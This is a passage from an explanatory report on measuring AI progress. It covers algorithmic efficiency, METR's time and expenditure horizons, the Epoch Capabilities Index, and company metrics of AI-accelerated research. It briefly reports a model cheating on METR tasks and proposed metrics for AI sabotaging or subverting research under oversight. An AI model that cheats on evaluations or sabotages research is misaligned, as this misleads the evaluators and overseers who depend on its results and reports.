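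Multiplied together, the individual gains and the original switch to Transformers should have produced a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. Even with generous published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total came to only about 76, or 290 times less than the gain they were trying to explain.

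They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. They trained both at a range of sizes and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same error. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer. At a lower error, which takes more computation to reach, it needed 29 times as much. On the curves they fitted, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

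Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, they estimated three gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the 2022 finding that developers should increase data in proportion to model size
- 2.6-fold from everything else

Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier.

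The frontier figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the curves extend about five powers of ten beyond the LSTM results. Changing the difference in steepness between the two curves by 25% in either direction, while holding the result at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and a similar effort might have improved the LSTMs.

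Scale dependence can't explain everything, either. Ho pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thought better data was the more likely reason.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider the experiments conclusive evidence that algorithmic efficiency isn't just a fixed multiplier. That seems right for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because the Transformer's advantage grew within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The size of that advantage at the frontier is much less certain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts it at only 10 to 50 times at large scale, but also reports that some improvements that depend on computation do little or even hurt performance until developers scale them up.

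### When an algorithm needs more computation to work

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show how this affects the measurement. In the standard one, capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* stands for the quality of the algorithms and *T* for training computation. In an extreme version of scale dependence,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller, so better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them.

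| *T* | *A* | *C* = *A* × *T* | *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten under both formulas. Under the second formula, raising *A* again to 1,000 adds nothing. If *T* then rises to 1,000, capability under that formula increases a hundredfold, because the extra computation also makes the better algorithms usable.

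Suppose the second formula is true but researchers assume the first and calculate *A* as *C*/*T*. Let the real *A* stay at 1,000 while computation grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000 over three years. Capability goes from 100 to 10,000 to 1,000,000, so *C*/*T* goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The researchers would report that algorithms had improved tenfold a year, even though the algorithms had not changed. If computation reached 10,000 in the fourth year, *C*/*T* would stay at 1,000 and algorithms would seem to have stopped improving.

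If real algorithms behaved at all like this, a system trying to improve itself on fixed hardware would gain less than past estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because computation was growing. A system with fixed computation could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't estimate from past data how many it would find.

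### When an effective FLOP keeps its size

Effective compute works as a unit if an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale we want to compare. The changes to Transformers since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested nearly meet this condition. Reversing four of them together meant that training needed about 1.33 times as much computation, and this ratio changed little with scale. A laboratory that already uses Transformers could reasonably count these four changes as equivalent to a third more chips.

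The switch from LSTMs to Transformers doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a company trains one Transformer on 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and a second on 10<sup>23</sup>, using the same algorithm. Effective compute has grown tenfold when measured in Transformer FLOP, but about 24-fold when measured in LSTM FLOP, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM has also grown by a factor of 2.4.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. If developers keep the design fixed and increase computation at the historical rate, algorithmic efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

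A figure for effective compute needs a reference algorithm and a scale. For a self-improving system, the most useful reference is usually the version that built the new one, tested with the amount of computation the new version will have. If the new version has a different architecture, engineers should repeat the comparison at several scales before they count its efficiency as extra computation.

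## What do current scales of AI capability measure?

Effective compute describes an improvement as extra input, so using it requires a separate way to tell whether two models are equally good. Three scales provide one. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into a single number. METR's newer expenditure horizon is the budget at which people start to get better results than an AI system working alone.

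### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began by collecting 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timing people on them. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Skilled engineers made more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had no usable times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

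AI agents, which are models equipped with tools such as a command line, then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with task length in place of the opponent's strength.

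The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, the curve gives these results:

| Task length for people | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
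| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 50 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

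### Is one doubling as large as another?

Minutes form a ratio scale, but doubling the horizon may not always be the same gain in ability. In METR's formula, every doubling counts as the same gain as long as β stays the same. In the example above, a doubling multiplies the odds of success on any task by about 1.8. When a model's horizon goes from one hour to two, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 64%. Its success rate on 100-hour tasks rises by the same amount when its horizon goes from 100 hours to 200.

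Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's later set of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, a family of methods from school testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They let the data determine how difficulty changes with the logarithm of human time, instead of assuming that it rises in a straight line.

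The line was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The new estimates also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures tried, although most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

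Outside the flat stretch, the relationship was nearly linear, so a doubling of the horizon was a fairly constant step in difficulty over most of the range. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After they adjusted the zero and unit of the ability scale, the abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's numbers may therefore be a better measure of general ability on its tasks than of task length.

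We don't yet know the answer for 100 and 200 hours, because the longest tasks in METR's set take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the straight line. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, and a steep stretch would make rapid progress look slow.

Hours of time horizon also can't be added together the way kilowatt-hours can. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

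An AI system's time horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to solve some of METR's own software problems. AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. On similar work, a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be between about 33 minutes and two hours if based on maintainers' times.

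### The end of the task list

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed.

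Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the new task set was by then nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it gave the horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described the chart as ending there. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates that runs to November 2026, has no entry on time horizons after March.

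METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but didn't consider them robust. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, equivalent to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The upper two figures are also far beyond METR's longest task, so they depend on the shape of the curve where METR has no data.

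Longer tasks exist elsewhere. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and says that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. But a program that already exists is an unusually exact specification. Kwa and colleagues rated their own tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. (They improved at a similar rate on both kinds.)

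Automatic scoring may also overstate agents' abilities. METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) credits METR with finding a common unit for very different tasks, but points out that the time a task takes people can be a very poor measure of its difficulty for AI. AI systems still fail at some puzzles about space and simple physics that people solve in moments, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time and AI very little.

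### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI needs no stopwatch. Its method, which Ho and colleagues set out in the 2025 paper on benchmarks, starts from published test scores and assumes that each model has one ability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That was enough, because two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models scored on both. No single benchmark could cover the whole range of ability, because recent models get nearly everything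 right on easy benchmarks and early models would score zero on the hardest.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. In the original paper, the same models scored 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Sonnet's on the ECI and 46% higher on the original scale, so neither percentage is meaningful. The ratio of two differences between scores doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 2.28 in the paper, and it would be about 56% of the way from Sonnet to GPT-5 on any such scale.

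Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the S-shaped curve it chose to relate ability to benchmark scores. With a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, then to 88% and 95%. The method treats the rise from 50% to 73% as equal to the rise from 88% to 95% on every benchmark. A slightly different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but make one of those gains larger than the other, so the ECI is an interval scale only if we accept Epoch AI's curve.

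Epoch AI estimates all its scores together, so new results can change old scores. Its score for o1, for example, rose from 142.3 to 142.7 between two editions. In a newer version of the method, Epoch AI reports no uncertainty for Sonnet and GPT-5, but only because it measures every other model relative to those two.

Benchmarks provide little information near either end of the curve. With a slope of 1, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98% and one five units above scores 99%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. Almost every model scores close to zero on new, very hard benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of those benchmarks. The index therefore needs a steady supply of benchmarks that are moderately hard for current models. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* suggested testing how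 much this problem affects the index by adding older, saturated benchmarks and extending the series to models from before 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167.

### Uneven abilities

A single score can hide large differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their general ability predicted, and that several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham at Epoch AI analyzed much the same data and found that two numbers explain most of the variation in scores. One is close to the ECI, and he called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

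One argument for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Kwa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in METR's tasks, where different models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

The reply justifies using the ECI to compare models released years apart. But some of the correlation arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, ten-year-olds both read and run better than five-year-olds, so the two skills would be strongly correlated across all children, but reading scores would be a poor way to pick a running team. A company could train a model specifically for AI research and greatly speed up its own progress while the model's ECI score barely changed,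 as could also happen with Legg and Hutter's formula.

METR's time horizon covers a narrower range of tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In video understanding, it found that how long a task takes a human hardly predicted whether AI would succeed, so a time horizon there would mean little.

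### The expenditure horizon

METR's tasks are pass or fail, and the method doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend on them. Much AI research instead tries to make small improvements to a number, such as training time, within a budget. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring this kind of work with an expenditure horizon. Researchers give an agent an optimization problem and record its progress for each dollar spent on the model and on experiments. They then estimate how much progress people would make with the same money. Agents typically do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which they make equal progress.

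METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. By April, AI agents had received credit for four of the recent records, according to an earlier METR note (2026).

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which together took about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the model's estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

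Six models then started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record the most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the agents' work as minor adjustments to settings.

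These figures depend heavily on the estimate for people.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the models' order is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row and behind in the other two. Although dollars are a ratio unit, we can't say that Opus 4.8 is 1.4 times as good at optimization, because that ratio changes with the assumption. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the spending limit, so it depends on what the agent would have achieved with more money.

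The measure can also miss a gain in efficiency. Suppose one agent finds a 1% improvement for $200 and then gets stuck, and another needs $2,000 for the same improvement. People would need $2,500, so both agents have an expenditure horizon of $2,500. METR suggests a companion measure, the cost saving, which would be $2,300 for the first agent and $500 for the second.

If agents become more cost-effective than people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will no longer exist. METR notes that if this happened across AI research, it would count as automation by many definitions. The scale would therefore stop working at about the point where a self-improving system no longer needed human researchers. In that case, METR suggests reporting the cost of each 1% improvement instead.

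Newer models probably do better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a report by the company Prime Intellect on 153 runs of a related contest, scores Claude Fable 5 at 81.7% and Opus 4.8 at 39.4%. The report uses a different scoring system, so we can't convert these results into expenditure horizons.

### Do the scales show acceleration?

GPT-5 has been measured on all three scales, with a time horizon of 214 minutes, an ECI of 150 and an expenditure horizon of $0. It could complete many self-contained tasks that take people hours, but it couldn't improve a program that experts had already spent two years refining. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes and an ECI of about 126. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew more than fiftyfold while the ECI rose by 19%.

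The two results are consistent because steady gains in ECI points correspond to exponential gains in time horizon, just as steady gains in Elo correspond to exponential gains in odds. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year would double the horizon every four months.

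Both scales show progress speeding up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a change in the trend in April of that year, when the yearly gain in ability rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units, a factor of 1.95. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that the doubling time of the horizon had fallen from seven months to about four, which is 1.75 times as fast. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both scales rate many of the same models and include a lot of coding. The method Ho and colleagues used also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

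The most likely cause is the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Every model that set a new ECI high after October 2024 was of this kind, although the estimated change in pace came a few months before the first such model. The ECI has since risen at a fairly constant rate. GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, a rate of about 16 points a year. Progress therefore seems to have sped up once rather than continued to accelerate. METR's time horizon can't be used to confirm this for 2026 because its tasks are too easy for the best models.

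METR has measured the expenditure horizon of only six models on one problem, which isn't enough data to tell yet whether the horizon is accelerating. It rose from $0 to $3,300, but a percentage growth rate can't be calculated from zero, and NanoGPT is far smaller than the models that AI companies train. Developers also greatly increased their spending on chips and researchers over these years, so a faster rise on any of the three scales wouldn't by itself be enough to determine how much AI had contributed to its own improvement.

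## How do AI companies measure whether AI is speeding up AI research?

A new model can score much higher than its predecessor on tests and still do little to speed up AI research. It may lack the skills that the research needs, or the supply of chips may be what limits progress. AI companies have therefore begun to publish measurements from their own research departments, such as how much code AI writes, how much of the work it leads and how much faster staff think it makes them. Most of these measure activity rather than research progress.

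### Counting code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only production code, and it may be too low because Anthropic can't trace every line.

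The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day. If an AI now writes 80 of those 100 lines, its share is 80% but output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and the AI adds 400, its share is also 80%, but output is five times as high.

Anthropic also reports output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. An AI may write 200 lines where a careful engineer would write 50, and someone then has to read all 200. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

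Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the company would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save that time. The fixes made its product more reliable, which may or may not help it build the next model.

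### Set research tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

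| | Speed-up | Time for a run that used to take an hour | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3× | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Skilled researcher, after 4–8 hours | 4× | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52× | 1.2 minutes | 58.8 minutes |

Mythos Preview's speed-up is 17 times Opus 4's, but the model saves less than one and a half times as many minutes. The speed-up matters more to a researcher who wants to run as many experiments as possible on the same chips, and the minutes saved matter more to someone who needs to run the program once.

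Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The heavily refined NanoGPT code left much less room, and METR's best agent gained only about 1.5% on it. Anthropic's test is still good evidence that newer models are better at this kind of work, because every model gets the same task.

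In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured how much the agents narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

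Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

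Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody has established how common each kind of moment is, but if they were equally common, a model that won 64% of one and 20% of the other would win 42% overall.

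### Shares of work and hours of work

Since September 2026, Anthropic has also reported how much of its AI research Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The first of these is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the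 areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

These levels form an ordinal scale. A step from AL3 to AL4 gives the AI a larger role but doesn't save a fixed amount of time. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time people used to spend on the work. If the 26% that Claude leads now takes no time and everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1.35 times as fast. If another 64% also takes half as long because Claude collaborates on it, research goes about 2.4 times as fast. If people spend as much time supervising and correcting Claude as they used to spend doing the work, research doesn't speed up. The index would be the same in all three cases.

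OpenAI instead compares how long its agents run with how long its staff work. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where a workday is eight hours. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

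At that rate, each researcher uses about 25 hours of agent time a day, equivalent to four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Like a token count, the figure can also fall when agents improve. If a new agent did the same jobs in half the time, the figure would drop from 3.1 to about 1.6.

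OpenAI also reports that the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices it charges customers. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. That could mean that people still do most of the planning, though a plan may be short and still matter a great deal.

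The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. This is a more direct measure of research progress than hours, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without agents.

### Asking people and timing them

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

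That finding came from a randomized trial that METR published in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

The trial tested tools from early 2025 on software its participants already knew extremely well, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps Anthropic's staff today. Its lasting result is the gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured times. Even just after finishing the work, the programmers were wrong about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down.

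METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. Many participants also left out of the trial tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial would underestimate its benefit. It also becomes harder to find people willing to work without AI for a comparison as AI becomes more useful.

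Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's estimates. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) argued that a staff survey about an earlier model provided little evidence of the overall level of risk. It criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. The poll of 130 people was larger than METR's trial, but its size doesn't correct for errors that most respondents share.

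A fourfold gain for each researcher also wouldn't bring the next model four times sooner, because part of the work is waiting for training runs to finish, and some of what researchers produce never gets used. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Testing for a doubling

Anthropic also tests whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. As of September 2026, it had not found one.

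Anthropic can measure how fast its models are improving by plotting their scores on a capability index, such as the ECI, against their release dates and comparing the slope before and after a chosen date. The ratio of the two slopes doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit, but it does assume that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

The chosen date can decide the result. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's estimates after it added Mythos Preview to the chart:

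| Date where the trend changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Release of Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The pace of progress slightly less than doubles using the first date and far more than doubles using the second. The second slope covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Estimating by eye from the chart, we see a rise of about 8 points in that time. A rise of that size had previously taken about six months, so the ratio would be closer to three.

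The doubling has to be sustained because a single good model can sharply raise the rate of improvement for a short time. Suppose a company's scores have been rising by 15 points a year, and then a new model gains 8 points in two months. That is a rate of 48 points a year, more than three times the old one. If scores then rise by 15 points over the next year, the average over the full 14 months is about 20 points a year, or 1.3 times the old rate.

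Even a lasting increase might not be due to AI, because the company may also have hired more researchers or bought more chips. It therefore has to estimate how fast it would have progressed with those additions but without AI's help. Suppose progress becomes 2.4 times as fast, and the company estimates that the extra staff and chips alone would have made it 1.6 times as fast. AI then accounts for a factor of 1.5, which is below the threshold. If the estimate for staff and chips is 1.2 instead, AI accounts for a factor of 2, and the company passes the threshold even though its measured progress is the same.

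This calculation attributes to AI any gain that the other inputs don't explain, which is the same weakness that estimates of algorithmic efficiency have. If a researcher had a brilliant idea without AI's help, the calculation would count the resulting gain as AI's contribution. The inputs also affect one another. Agents that write experiments quickly are more useful to a company with spare chips, so we can't always separate the agents' contribution from that of the chips.

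We can also start with how much AI helps each researcher and ask how much that improves the final model. Suppose computing power stays fixed and progress rises with the square root of the work that researchers do. Fourfold productivity then doubles the pace of progress. If progress rises with the cube root instead, fourfold productivity speeds it up by a factor of only 1.6, and doubling the pace would take an eightfold gain. So Anthropic's staff could be right that they produce four times as much, even if Anthropic is also right that AI hasn't doubled the pace of progress. In their model of the feedback loop, Whitfill and Cunningham are least certain about how an AI model's capabilities affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they have asked companies to release more of the relevant data.

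Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) drew on unusually extensive access to the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers progress faster. Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, because according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

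### Fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could track. The metrics cover how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work.

- Experiments would record how well AI does research tasks, how AI alone compares with people alone and with mixed teams, whether oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage the research, whether models tend to misbehave, and how quickly algorithmic efficiency rises.
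- Surveys would ask staff how they use AI and how much it helps, and how far it influences important decisions, such as which model to train or release.
- Operational records would show how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work turns out to be defective at each level of review, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research.
- Company data would include the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power between activities, the share of research spending that goes on computation, and the actions that AI may take without approval.

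Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, since none is reliable alone. For example, a company that spends $800 million on computation and $200 million on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it raises its computing budget to $1.8 billion and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 90%. That could mean agents are doing work the company would otherwise have hired researchers to do, or that the company has started a larger training run. If most of the extra computation goes to running models inside the company, automation becomes the more likely explanation.

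The comparison between AI, people and mixed teams comes closest of the 14 to directly measuring AI's help. It is expensive because the company has to recruit skilled people to do the same tasks, and it is hard to repeat because next year's participants will have different skills. A company may also prefer not to publish the results, since the public may worry about jobs or loss of control if AI does better alone, and the marketing of autonomous agents suffers if mixed teams do much better.

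Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect guide, because safety research can take a lot of staff time while needing fewer chips than training a frontier model.

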